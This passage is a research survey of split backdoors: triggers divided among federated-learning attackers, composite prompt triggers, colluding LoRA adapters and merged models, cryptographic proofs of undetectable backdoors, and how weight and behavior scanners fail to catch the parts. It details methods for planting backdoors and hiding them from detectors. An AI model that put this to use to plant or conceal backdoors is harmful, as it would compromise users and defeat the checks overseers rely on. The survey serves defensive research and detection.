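A backdoor that works well with all its parts present can also work with only some of them. Researchers often test only the complete set, as Zhang and colleagues did with their two documents. The most thorough tests of incomplete sets come from federated learning, a way of training one model on many people's data, where researchers have studied split triggers since 2020.

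### Splitting a trigger among participants

In federated learning, the participants keep their data to themselves. In each round of training, a server sends the current model to some of them. Each one trains a copy on their own data and returns the change in its weights, called an update. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the shared model:

G′ = G + (η/n) Σ (Lᵢ − G).

Here G is the shared model's weights, Lᵢ is participant i's weights after local training, n is the number of participants in the round, and η sets the step size.

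The server never sees the training data, so a malicious participant can train on poisoned examples and send back the resulting update. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) argues that nobody can ensure that millions of participants are all honest. In one experiment, eight malicious participants out of 80,000 were enough to give a word-prediction model a backdoor that worked half the time.

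In *DBA*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) divided a trigger among several malicious participants and called this a distributed backdoor attack. In their main image experiments, the complete trigger was four short white bars near the top-left corner. Each of four attackers added a different bar to some of their own images and gave those images the attackers' target label. No training image contained all four bars, but the attackers wanted the model to respond to all four together.

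For comparison, a single attacker trained on the complete trigger. On handwritten digits, the split backdoor still worked on 89% of images after 50 rounds, compared with 21% for the single attacker's. Xie and colleagues also published a picture of a 4 that the model still classified as a 4 with any one bar added, but as a 2 with all four. They concluded that splitting makes a backdoor more effective, longer-lasting and harder to detect. *Unveiling Hidden Threats* (2025) also says that splitting makes individual participants less conspicuous, but that it weakens the attack.

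### More attackers or smaller pieces?

The comparison changed the number of attackers as well as whether the trigger was split, because the split attack had four attackers and the other had one. Xie and colleagues matched the total number of trigger pixels, but four attackers still send more poisoned updates than one.

Some of Xie and colleagues' results suggest that this mattered. They tested the single-attacker and split attacks against FoolsGold, a defense that gives less weight to participants who keep sending similar updates. On the digits, FoolsGold gave the single attacker a weight of 1.00 and the four attackers a combined weight of 3.98, and they attributed the split attack's success to the larger total. In an appendix, they let the single attacker act as many times as the group, with a smaller share of poisoned examples each time. The split attack then did better on two datasets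 and worse on two. When they reduced the single attacker's data instead, the split backdoor still lasted longer.

In November 2026, Lian and colleagues reviewed nineteen studies of split backdoor attacks and found none that compared attackers using a split trigger with the same attackers using the full one. They also checked fifteen papers that used Xie and colleagues' attack as a benchmark, mostly to evaluate defenses, and none tested whether a single piece of the trigger worked on its own.

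They then ran the missing comparison in 875 training runs. Most runs had 100 participants, and the server picked ten of them each round. The table gives the average attack success rate over five runs on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs.

| Attackers | Trigger each one trains on | When the attack ends | 100 rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | All four pieces | 51.5% | 17.2% |
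| Four | All four pieces | 87.0% | 53.2% |
| Four | One piece each | 86.4% | 43.6% |

Going from one attacker to four, with the same trigger, added about 36 points at both times. Dividing the trigger among the four made almost no difference at first but later lowered the result by nearly ten points.

The pattern was similar elsewhere. Adding attackers raised the success rate in every run of all 30 settings, by an average of 7.5 to 83.4 points depending on the setting. Splitting the trigger changed the rate by −16.5 to +18.5 points where both versions had the same amount of tuning. On two small networks, the split trigger did at least as well as the full one on average when the attackers trained for longer. Splitting had at first seemed to lower the success rate by up to 56 points, but Lian and colleagues had chosen the initial training length to suit the full trigger.

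They also repeated the original type of experiment, in which each attacker sends one enlarged update. After 100 further rounds, the split backdoor was 8.5 points ahead of a single attacker who sent one update, much as Xie and colleagues had reported. But four attackers who each used the full trigger were 22.8 points ahead of that single attacker. A single attacker who sent four updates came within 6.1 points of those four attackers. By the reported averages, that attacker was about 7 points ahead of the split attack.

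Lian and colleagues' results didn't support the claim about stealth either. On CIFAR-10, three defenses that filter or reweight updates limited the full-trigger attack to a success rate of 9% to 28%, and the split attack to 3% to 9%. Xie and colleagues had found that split updates were closer to the typical update than a single attacker's were, which could help them get past some filters, but they measured this with a defense that Lian and colleagues didn't test.

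### Where the pieces are

Splitting can help when the pieces are far apart. When Lian and colleagues moved the four bars from one corner of the image to all four corners, the split backdoor overtook the full-trigger one. On the CIFAR-10 network in the table, it was 7.1 points ahead when the attack ended and 16.6 points ahead 100 rounds later. The move raised the split backdoor's later success rate by 28.5 points and the full-trigger one's by only 2.3. Split backdoors also did better on a second network, on grayscale copies of the photographs, and on German traffic signs, though by less than three points on the signs.

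Xie and colleagues had found the opposite. Their attack did badly with the pieces in the corners, and they suspected that the network couldn't recognize pieces so far apart as one pattern, because it processes an image in small neighborhoods. The two experiments aren't equivalent, since the attackers sent single enlarged updates in one and ordinary updates over many rounds in the other. The corner layout also failed for Lian and colleagues on two small networks, where the split backdoor trailed by about 63 points, and they didn't retry it there with longer training.

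Still, Xie and colleagues' explanation assumes that the model has to recognize the four pieces as one pattern. If the model learns each piece as a separate trigger, the distance between the pieces should matter less.

### Several triggers instead of one

To find out what the models had learned, Lian and colleagues measured the attack success rate for every combination of the four pieces. They tested 60 models from each of three training methods and classified each model using the thresholds τ = 0.8 and ε = 0.2.

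| Each attacker trains on | Every piece needed | One piece enough | Partial composition | Full trigger below 80% | Best piece's rate as a share of the full trigger's (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One piece | 0 | 19 | 24 | 17 | 86% |
| Two pieces, overlapping | 0 | 5 | 51 | 4 | 62% |
| All four pieces | 0 | 0 | 57 | 3 | 19% |

None of the split-trained models needed every piece to activate the backdoor. A single piece was enough in 19 (44%) of the 43 models where the full trigger reached at least 80%, a count that excludes the 17 models where it fell short. In the typical split-trained model, adding the other three pieces to the most effective one gained only 13 points, compared with 76 points in a model trained on the full trigger.

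One would expect this from the training data, because every poisoned image had a single piece and the attacker's label, which taught the model that one piece is enough. Xie and colleagues had noticed that the full trigger worked better than any piece, but four separate triggers used together would also work better than any one of them. If each piece worked on 60% of images and the pieces failed independently, all four would fail together on 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, of images, so the full trigger would work on about 97%.

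The models trained on the full trigger didn't pass either. Single pieces of the trigger mostly had weak effects, so the failures probably come from larger incomplete sets, such as three bars out of four, which these models weren't trained to ignore.

These results come from image classifiers with small visible patches, so we can't tell from them how backdoors in language models behave. But they are a reason not to assume that a part is inactive just because the attacker intended it to be.

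### Training against incomplete triggers

Huang and colleagues' Composite Backdoor Attack instead trains the model to respond normally to incomplete sets of keys, using counterexamples that pair them with the normal answer. The attacker needs enough of these counterexamples. On GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the key in the instruction activated the backdoor by itself on 3.4% of inputs, but this rose to 35.1% when Huang and colleagues used half as many counterexamples. Counterexamples can also slightly reduce the success of the complete trigger, so the attacker has some reason not to add too many.

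Attackers in federated learning could also use counterexamples, but these would only teach the model to ignore each piece. At least one attacker would also have to train on images with the complete trigger. The trigger would then no longer be split among the participants as Xie and colleagues intended, although the backdoor in the finished model might activate only when the complete trigger is present.

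### Prompts, adapters and merged models

The same thresholds can be applied to published results for other split backdoors. The table uses the highest rate reported for any incomplete set.

| Where the parts are | Complete set | Highest incomplete rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two prompt sections, LLaMA-7B | 100% | 2.1% | Necessary composition |
| The same, without counterexamples | 99.97% | 99.96% | Independently effective |
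| Two chat messages, Mistral-7B | 99.65% | 1.4% | Necessary composition |
| Two chat messages, Llama-3-8B | 89.0% | 59.8% | Partial composition |
| Two adapters, Qwen2.5-7B | 91.1% | 0% | Necessary composition |
| Two adapters, image generator SDXL | 98.7% | 4.6% | Necessary composition |
| Two merged models, Llama 2 | 71.9% | 29.0% | Complete set too weak |
| Two merged models, Llama 3 | 81.0% | 23.3% | Partial composition |
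| Two merged models, Mistral | 85.4% | 26.2% | Partial composition |

The prompt results are from Huang and colleagues, and the chat results are from Tong and colleagues. The Qwen adapters are the pair from *Colluding LoRA*, the SDXL adapters are from *LoRango*, and the merged models are from Li and colleagues.

The attacks that pass include deliberate steps to keep incomplete sets inactive. Huang and colleagues used counterexamples, *Colluding LoRA* trained each adapter to refuse harmful requests when used alone, and the *LoRango* adapters contain paths that cancel out until the partner is present. These steps don't always work, as the Llama-3-8B chat model shows, but there is little evidence that parts stay inactive without them.

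Wang and colleagues' MergeBackdoor took the same kind of step by training each model to ignore the trigger. It probably passes too, because Lian and colleagues' definition counts only inputs whose correct label differs from the attacker's, so a separate model isn't counted as triggered when the attacker's label is the correct answer.

Some of the classifications are close. The test of the merged models used 520 harmful requests, so chance alone could move a rate by three or four points, which might be enough to change the Llama 3 pair's classification.

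### When a clean model is already over the limit

The Mistral pair had no chance of passing, because the unmodified models were already over the 20% limit. One simple correction is to ask what share of the requests that a clean model handles safely become harmful answers after the modification. If c is the clean model's rate and r is the modified model's, and if the modified model still fails wherever the clean one did, this share is

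(r − c) / (1 − c).

For the worse of the two modified Mistral models, the rate rose from 21.9% to 26.2%, which is 5.5% of the possible increase (4.3/78.1). The other model became slightly safer. The merged model's rate was 85.4%, compared with 24.0% for a merge of the originals, which is 80.8% of the possible increase (61.4/76.0). With this correction, the Mistral pair narrowly passes.

The Llama 3 pair still fails. Its weaker member went from 1.0% to 23.3%, which gives 22.5%, so nearly all of its harmful answers are due to the modification. The uncorrected test treats the two pairs alike, although only one of them contains a model that the attacker made noticeably less safe. (The modified Mistral models had other faults, including a large loss of general ability.)

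### Testing every combination

Lian and colleagues recommend that researchers report results for each piece alone and for larger incomplete sets, as well as for the full trigger. With two parts, this means testing each part alone and then both together, which is little work for anyone who already has both.

If a part works alone, a defender can discover the backdoor without having the other parts. Even a part that passes the test may not be well hidden, since ε = 0.2 allows it to act on one input in five. At that rate, a tester who tried 20 suitable, independent inputs would have about a 99% chance of seeing the behavior at least once. The tester would need to know the right key if the backdoor has a trigger, but ordinary harmful requests would be enough for adapters or merged models that need no trigger.

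The advantage can become a problem when the defender tries to remove the backdoor. Deleting any one malicious adapter disables a backdoor that needs the full set, but it may change very little if one of the remaining adapters is enough on its own. Repairing a single model carries a similar risk, because the repair might remove the model's response to the full trigger and leave a piece that still works.

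Lian and colleagues tested for this with three repair methods on CIFAR-10 models. Two of them retrain the model on clean images, one after first disabling some of its units, and both left the backdoors in place. The third, Neural Cleanse, reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the model to ignore it. It worked better but lowered normal accuracy by 5.6 to 9.6 points. The table gives the success rate of the full trigger before and after Neural Cleanse on one network.

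| Position of the pieces | Attackers trained on the full trigger | Attackers trained on one piece each |
|---|---|---|
| Close together | 87.0% → 20.9% | 86.4% → 11.7% |
| In the four corners | 85.7% → 35.4% | 92.7% → 58.4% |

The split backdoor was easier to repair than the full-trigger backdoor when its pieces were close together, but when they were in the corners, its success rate after repair was 23 points higher, and it was higher in all five runs. Lian and colleagues don't know why, but a defense tested only on the usual compact layout could look more effective than it is.

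In these experiments, no repair removed the full trigger (a rate below 20%) while leaving a strong piece behind (a rate of at least 50%). In the corner layout, the best remaining piece worked on only 11.2% of images. But on the second network, with the pieces close together, the repair left the split backdoor with average rates of 19.0% for the full trigger and 23.3% for the best piece. Someone who checked only the full trigger would have recorded a rate just under the 20% limit and missed a piece slightly above it.

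## Is there a limit to what inspecting one component can reveal?

A part that stays inactive in every test may still have unusual weights, so a scanner could search for those without waiting for bad behavior. In principle, though, an attacker can divide information so that neither part contains any trace of it. Cryptographers call this secret sharing, and Tong and colleagues modeled their chat backdoor on it.

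### Splitting one bit

Suppose the secret is a single bit b, which is 1 if a pair of components is malicious and 0 if it is harmless. A fair coin flip determines a random bit r. The first component receives r, and the second receives r XOR b, which equals r if b is 0 and the opposite of r if b is 1.

| Secret b | First share, r | Second share, r XOR b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
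| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Whatever the secret bit b is, each share is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so an inspector with only one share has no test that can beat chance at guessing b. An inspector with both shares can find b by comparing them, since they match when b is 0 and differ when b is 1.

The method extends to k parts. The first k − 1 parts receive independent coin flips, and the last receives the XOR of those flips and b. Any k − 1 parts then look like independent coin flips, so an inspector who tested three of four parts together would still learn nothing about b.

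This is much stronger than necessary composition, which only limits how often the hidden behavior appears when parts are missing. A perfect share also has no unusual weights or other traces.

### A bound for any detector

Real components will usually differ from clean ones at least slightly. A scanner reduces each component to some features, such as the size of an adapter's update or its answers to test prompts. Let P be the distribution of those features among clean components and Q the distribution among malicious ones. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of outcomes:

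TV(P, Q) = max |Q(F) − P(F)|, over all sets F.

A detector flags a component when its features fall in some set F. Its true positive rate (TPR), the share of malicious components that it flags, is Q(F). Its false positive rate (FPR), the share of clean components that it flags, is P(F). If the distance is at most ε, then

TPR − FPR = Q(F) − P(F) ≤ TV(P, Q) ≤ ε.

(This ε is a distance between distributions, while the ε in the definition of necessary composition is a success rate.) A detector that makes some decisions at random is choosing among such sets, so its average can't exceed ε either. This limit doesn't depend on how the detector works, so it also applies to a more powerful detector that uses the same features.

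For example, suppose a scanner gives each adapter a low, medium or high risk score.

| Score | Clean adapters | Malicious adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 65% |
| Medium | 25% | 27% |
| High | 5% | 8% |

Flagging only high scores catches 8% of malicious adapters and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, a difference of 3 percentage points. Flagging medium scores as well raises these rates to 35% and 30%, a difference of 5 points. No other rule gives a larger difference, so the distance is 0.05.

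Suppose a repository has 10,000 adapters, two of which are the halves of a split backdoor, and ε is 0.05. To keep false alarms manageable, the repository sets the false positive rate at 1%, so its detector can catch at most 6% of malicious adapters. It gets about 100 false alarms and expects to catch at most 2 × 0.06 = 0.12 malicious adapters, so at most about one alarm in 830 is real. Removing either half would disable the backdoor, but the chance of catching at least one is at most 12%. To catch half of all malicious adapters, the repository would have to accept a false positive rate of at least 45%, or about 4,500 false alarms.

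### The choice of features

The value of ε depends on which features the detector uses. For example, the size of an adapter's update might barely differ between clean and malicious adapters, while its direction differs a lot. Calculating a feature from the weights can lose information but can't add any, so no such feature separates the two groups better than the complete weights do. Neither does the model's behavior, since the adapter and the base model together determine how it responds to a prompt. If ε were 0.05 for the complete weights, no scan or test of the adapter alone could exceed the limit, but if it is 0.05 only for one feature, the defender can look for a better one.

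A defender can also inspect several components together. In the XOR example, the distance is 0 for each share and 1 for the pair. *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports a similar contrast in attacks split among AI agents. Detectors limited to one fragment missed the signal, but some views of the assembled whole recovered it.

A detector's failure doesn't prove that ε is small. Suppose every clean adapter scores 50 on some measure, while half the malicious ones score 0 and half score 100. A random malicious adapter then scores higher than a clean one half the time, so ranking adapters by score looks no better than guessing. But a detector that flagged every score except 50 would make no mistakes.

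### Why weights make imperfect shares

XOR hides the secret completely because each share is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A model's weights can't be uniformly random in this way, because the model would do nothing useful, and each part of a split backdoor has to work well enough for someone to choose it.

The two modified models in Li and colleagues' attack, H + R and H − R, resemble secret shares, since each contains the harmful change H under a mask R that cancels in the merge. But with ordinary numbers, a random mask hides a known change well only if it is much larger than the change. Suppose H shifts one weight by 1 unit, R is normally distributed noise, and clean models contain the same kind of noise. Keeping the statistical distance between clean and modified models at 0.05 then requires noise with a standard deviation of about 8 units. If H shifts 10,000 weights by 1 unit each and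 the inspector knows the pattern, the evidence from all of them adds up, and the noise on each weight has to be about 800 units. Noise on that scale would probably ruin the model. A smaller mask might be enough against an inspector who doesn't know the pattern.

The parts of published split backdoors leave traces. Li and colleagues' modified models lost general ability, and each of Ding's adapters made harmful answers more likely. The pieces of image triggers that Lian and colleagues tested revealed even more. The best piece typically worked nearly as often as the full trigger, whereas a piece of a perfectly split trigger would have had no effect on its own.

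Narrow training can also leave traces that have nothing to do with a trigger. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with their originals. The researchers ran both versions on random web text and averaged the difference in their internal activations over the first few words. When they added this difference back to a fine-tuned model's activations, the model wrote text resembling its training data, even in reply to unrelated prompts. An AI investigator with access to these results was more than 30 times better at identifying specific details of the training than one that could only chat with the models.

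The researchers suspect that these traces are a form of overfitting. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed them, but in some cases it also made the models learn the intended behavior less well. An attacker could also mix in unrelated text and might face the same tradeoff, although none of these models contained a split backdoor.

Scanners have also found traces in ordinary backdoored adapters, which contain the whole backdoor. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports that poisoned updates concentrate more of their strength in a few directions than clean ones do. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a behavioral test caught all 30 poisoned adapters when its prompts included phrases similar to the trigger, but missed four or five when they didn't. The study included only four clean adapters, so it gives little evidence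 of how much harmless adapters vary.

Calculating ε for real components requires knowing both that variation and the distribution of malicious weights, which depends on the attacker's method. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) describes backdoor detection in image classifiers as a test between two unknown distributions, and the same description fits adapters. The bound is certain, but nobody knows whether ε is closer to 0.05 or to 1 for the components of a well-made split backdoor.

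### Undetectable backdoors in a single model

An attacker can also hide a backdoor by making the evidence too hard to find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under certain assumptions, no efficient algorithm can distinguish some backdoored models from clean ones. An efficient algorithm has a running time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Unlike a secret share, the model may contain enough information to reveal the backdoor, but extracting that information would take too long.

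Their first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored classifier treats one part of its input as a message and another part as a signature, and changes its answer if the signature is valid. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), no efficient tester who only queries the model and lacks the key can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. Eggen and colleagues note that an inspector who reads the weights could easily find the signature check. The inspector still couldn't produce a valid signature without the key.

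The second construction is undetectable even to an inspector who has all the weights and training data, but it works only for certain simple networks. In the main example, the network calculates many features of the form

cos(2π(g · x + c)),

where x is the input, g is a list of random numbers, and c is a random offset. Training doesn't change g or c, and only sets how much each feature counts toward the answer. An honest trainer draws the numbers in g from a bell curve. The attacker draws them from a distribution that looks the same to any efficient test, but for a secret key s, the product g · s is almost always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to the input therefore shifts each cosine by about half a cycle:

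cos(2π(g · (x + s) + c)) ≈ −cos(2π(g · x + c)).

Every feature changes sign, so their weighted sum does too, and the classifier gives the opposite answer. An inspector would have to solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) to detect the altered distribution efficiently, and cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for another simple network, assuming that sparse PCA is hard. Sparse PCA is the problem of detecting a faint pattern that involves only a few of the many coordinates in noisy data.

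The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. A customer who verified every training step could still receive a backdoored model, unless they also supplied or checked those numbers. Anyone who sees an input before and after the attacker changes it can steal the key by subtracting one from the other, then use it on any other input.

These proofs show that, if their assumptions hold, no efficient scanner can catch every possible backdoor while accepting clean models, even when the file it examines contains the whole backdoor. They concern a complete backdoor in one model, so they don't establish that the halves of a split backdoor are undetectable. The second construction also doesn't apply to ordinary LoRA adapters, whose weights change during training.

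### What later work has answered

The 2022 proofs left open whether an inspector with unlimited computing power could do better. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) showed that, for some deep networks, it could not. The complete weights of the paper's backdoored and clean networks are provably close in total variation distance, so the bound on TPR − FPR applies directly. The proof requires that the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n numbers into m, that the later layers don't stretch or shrink differences too much, and that the inputs are whole numbers from a limited range. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the distance is about √(m/n), or 0.01 if the first layer compresses a million numbers into 100.

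This backdoor gives the attacker a change they can make to any input while keeping the output almost the same. That could help disguise something the network ought to notice, but it doesn't let the attacker choose any output they like. Clean networks of this type also have such changes, but no efficient algorithm can find one, so the attacker's advantage is knowing one in advance. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that someone without the key to the 2022 cosine construction can efficiently find misleading inputs at least as strong as the attacker's. That backdoor is therefore hard to detect but gives the attacker little special power.

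Other researchers have tried to extend the proofs to models that people use. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends them to networks whose honest training also ends with obfuscation, a step that scrambles a program without changing what it computes. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this far from practical.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, started with ordinary pre-trained image classifiers and hid a faint pattern under random noise in their final layers. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked more than 93% of the time. Their proof of undetectability assumes that sparse PCA is computationally hard, and it compares the backdoored model with a clean model that has the same kind of noise. Eggen and colleagues object that training wouldn't naturally produce such a noisy model. Choudhary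 and colleagues argue that a detector shouldn't reject the noisy model, because under their conditions it gives the same answers as the original. That is reasonable for a detector meant to judge only behavior, but a platform could also reject models with unexplained noise, and the proof doesn't rule that out. Eggen and colleagues' own attack strengthens directions that a classifier already uses to tell two classes apart. They conjecture, but haven't proved, that this attack is undetectable.

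In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the 2022 cosine backdoor with ordinary numerical libraries and no special cryptographic software. Their statistical tests found no evidence of a difference between backdoored and clean models. By default, they used an approximation of the distribution in the proof, so the tests don't fully confirm the theoretical guarantee.

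A defender may not need to judge the whole model in advance. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues studied a defender who sees one particular input and must decide whether it activates a backdoor (*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, 2024). They required the attacker's method to work for a randomly chosen trigger. An efficient defender can succeed if an efficient algorithm can learn the type of function the model computes from examples and the backdoor changes few enough other answers. But they proved that, under cryptographic assumptions, efficient defense is impossible for general polynomial-size circuits.

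Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a backdoor can sometimes be removed without being found. They illustrate the idea with a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. If the errors are independent, all three steps are correct about 61% of the time, so the most common answer over many choices of u is almost certainly right. They proved related results for models whose correct answers come close to certain mathematical forms, such as linear functions or polynomials, but the correct responses in an open-ended conversation have no such simple form.

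## How well do scanners do on single components?

Scanners for adapters and models either read the weights or run the model and examine its responses. The best weight scanners make almost no mistakes on the kinds of backdoor they were trained on, but some do no better than chance on other kinds. Their training examples haven't included split backdoors. Researchers have published only a few small tests on the parts of split backdoors, and the scanners mostly failed them.

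### The shape of an update

Singular value decomposition separates an adapter's update, ΔW = BA, into directions and gives each direction's strength, called its singular value. For example, the strongest direction has 80% of the total strength in an update with singular values of 8, 1 and 1, but only 40% in one with values of 4, 3 and 3. An ordinary backdoor teaches the model a simple rule, such as producing a fixed word whenever the trigger appears, so its update might look more like the first.

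*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built on this idea. It looks at one late layer of the model, where the adapter changes four matrices that control attention, the step in which each token uses information from other tokens. For each matrix, the scanner calculates five numbers: the largest singular value, the overall size of the update, the strongest direction's share of the total, how evenly the strength is spread across directions, and whether a few entries are much larger than the rest. Logistic regression, a simple classifier, turns the resulting 20 numbers into a suspicion score. The scanner never runs the model, so nobody has to guess the trigger.

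The researchers trained a separate classifier for each of three small models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters per model. The classifiers made no errors on 50 new clean and 50 new poisoned adapters per model. However, 50 clean adapters are too few to show that false alarms are rare enough for a large repository. A scanner that wrongly flags 5% of clean adapters would still have about an 8% chance of raising no false alarms in a test of 50, but it would flag about 500 of 10,000 clean adapters.

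The poisoned adapters were also much alike. Each responded to one of two triggers, a rare token or a short phrase. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues translated the strongest direction of one Llama matrix into a ranked list of vocabulary. For the most heavily poisoned adapters, the attacker's word ranked about fifth on average. For the most lightly poisoned, it usually wasn't in the top 20, though the scanner still caught those adapters.

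Researchers often compare scanners by AUC, the chance that a random backdoored adapter gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The overall size of the update had an average AUC of only 0.57 to 0.61 by itself. The measure of unusually large entries reached 0.98 on Llama but 0.79 on Gemma. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, simple size statistics separated poisoned adapters from clean ones perfectly, although there were only four clean ones. The traces a backdoor leaves evidently depend on the base model and on how the attacker trained the adapter.

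### Familiar and unfamiliar attacks

*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network to find the traces a backdoor leaves in an adapter. The scanner calculates the full updates to two attention matrices in every layer and stacks them like the color channels of an image. For Llama 2 7B, that makes 64 matrices with more than a billion numbers. A convolutional layer condenses them, and further layers classify the adapter as clean or backdoored. The researchers trained and tested the scanner on PADBench, their own collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters. Its accuracy was at least 98% on the kinds of attack it had trained on, and 100 training adapters were enough to reach 97%.

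PEFTGuard needs examples of the attack it is meant to detect. Sun and colleagues trained it on one of four kinds of backdoor and tested it on another. In 11 of the 12 combinations, its accuracy was between 50% and 64%. In six of them it was exactly 50%, which suggests that the scanner gave every adapter the same label. The AUCs were better, from 0.66 to 0.99, so the scanner often ranked backdoored adapters as more suspicious than clean ones but used the wrong threshold to separate them. A defender facing a new attack wouldn't know where to set that threshold. When the researchers trained on three kinds at once and combined several classifiers, accuracy on the fourth kind rose to between 90% and 95%.

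Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) argue in *Z-PEFT* that scanners should always be tested on attacks they haven't seen, because a defender rarely knows the attack in advance. Their scanner uses singular values again, but calculates them for every layer and separately for each attention head (one of the parallel units within a layer). They compared it with PEFTGuard and an earlier version of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' scanner, which reduces a whole adapter to five numbers. The table gives the average AUC on unfamiliar attacks.

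| Scanner | Trained on one other attack | Trained on three other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Z-PEFT | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| PEFTGuard | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Five-number scanner | 0.48 | 0.47 |

The five-number scanner did no better than guessing. The newer 20-number form might do better, but PADBench includes only two of the four matrices it needs. PEFTGuard was also at a disadvantage in the last column, because Pitzalis and colleagues stopped its training after 24 hours, before it had finished three passes through the data. The five-number scanner was much faster, though, which matters to a repository. On the same test adapters, it took 40 seconds, while Z-PEFT took about 14 minutes and PEFTGuard well over an hour.

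Even Z-PEFT's results depended heavily on which examples it was trained on. Its AUC was only 0.64 on one unfamiliar attack, although its training had included another attack on the same dataset. When the researchers left out adapters made with AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that gives different matrices different ranks, its AUC on them was 0.26, meaning it usually scored clean adapters as more suspicious than backdoored ones. PEFTGuard, trained only on ordinary LoRA, had an AUC of 0 on AdaLoRA.

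Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, found a similar reversal with adapters that have no trigger. Paul trained some adapters to prefer answers that people had rejected as harmful or unhelpful, and made others by writing a direction straight into the weights without any training. A classifier that learned from the trained adapters recognized new ones perfectly. But it gave every adapter of the untrained kind a lower suspicion score than any of the trained ones. (Those adapters also made the model produce gibberish, so a user would have noticed them anyway.)

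Among the 24 other adapters in the comparison, Paul found that those with higher suspicion scores tended to give more harmful answers, with a rank correlation of 0.72. This is encouraging for detecting adapters like Ding's, which also weaken refusals without a trigger. However, each of Paul's harmful adapters contained the whole harmful change, so the study doesn't show whether an adapter with only half of it would still get a high score.

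### Two tests on colluding adapters

Some splits are easy to undo. Promptfoo's *LoRA Unverified Product Poisoning* (2026) describes Dong and colleagues' attack on federated learning, in which an adapter's matrices A and B each pass filters that check size and similarity, and only their product is malicious. Z-PEFT, PEFTGuard and the 20-number scanner all work with the product, so this split alone wouldn't evade them. If the attacker divides the change between two adapters, a scanner would have to add the right two updates together, and a single file doesn't identify them.

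*Colluding LoRA* tests two weight scanners on the members of a colluding pair. The first, SafeLoRA, starts from two versions of a base model, one with safety training and one without. It subtracts their weights to get a safety direction, then measures how far an adapter's update points along it. This assumes that harmful adapters push against the safety training and that harmless ones don't.

In Ding's test, a benign adapter had the highest scores and an openly harmful one the lowest. The colluding adapters mostly fell between them, but the gaps were too small to separate the groups cleanly. Ding suspects that the safety direction also reflects how well a model follows instructions, and the colluding adapters follow them well. The comparison included only one benign adapter and one harmful one, so it is hard to tell how unusual the colluding adapters' scores were.

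Splitting can't completely hide a harmful change from a scanner that only measures a projection, because projections add up. If two adapters together scored −10 along the safety direction, at least one would have to score −5 or lower. The attacker can therefore at best halve the evidence in each adapter, although half might be small enough to pass for normal variation. Ding doesn't report a score for the combined adapters, so we can't tell whether SafeLoRA would have detected even those. Their harm may come from an interaction that a projection doesn't measure.

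The second scanner, PEFTGuard, was trained on PADBench and labeled both members of the Llama 3 pair benign. Ding's explanation is that their useful training made the weights resemble ordinary fine-tuning, and that PADBench contains no examples of this kind of attack. But PEFTGuard also does badly on complete backdoors of unfamiliar kinds, so its failure here may have little to do with the split. Ding reports no control test of PEFTGuard on an adapter that contains the whole harmful change. If PEFTGuard had labeled that adapter benign too, the split couldn't be what caused the failure.

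### Searching for the trigger

Trigger reconstruction tries to recover a backdoor's trigger from the model's behavior. For each label, Neural Cleanse, an early method for image classifiers, looks for the smallest change that makes the model give that label to almost any image. If most labels need a change to about 300 pixels and one needs only 15, the small change is probably a trigger. The method assumes that the trigger is small and that it already works in the model being scanned.

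Searching for a trigger is harder in text because one word can't change gradually into another. PICCOLO, which estimates how likely each word is to belong to a trigger, classified 76% of adapters correctly in Sun and colleagues' test on movie reviews, compared with 99% for PEFTGuard. PICCOLO doesn't suit tasks with free-form answers because they have no short list of labels to go through.

The separate models in a MergeBackdoor pair don't meet the second condition. Wang and colleagues ran existing detectors on their models before and after merging, and concluded that even the detectors given the most information about the attack failed to identify the separate models. In their instructions for reproducing the work, they recommend checking the merged model as the defense.

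Checking the merged model may not be enough, because some detectors also miss backdoors that are already active. *BadMerging*, in which the attacker supplies one complete backdoor, reports that the detectors Neural Cleanse and MM-BD missed it both in the attacker's own model and after merging. In Lian and colleagues' experiments, Neural Cleanse weakened many split triggers, but the models they repaired already contained all the pieces.

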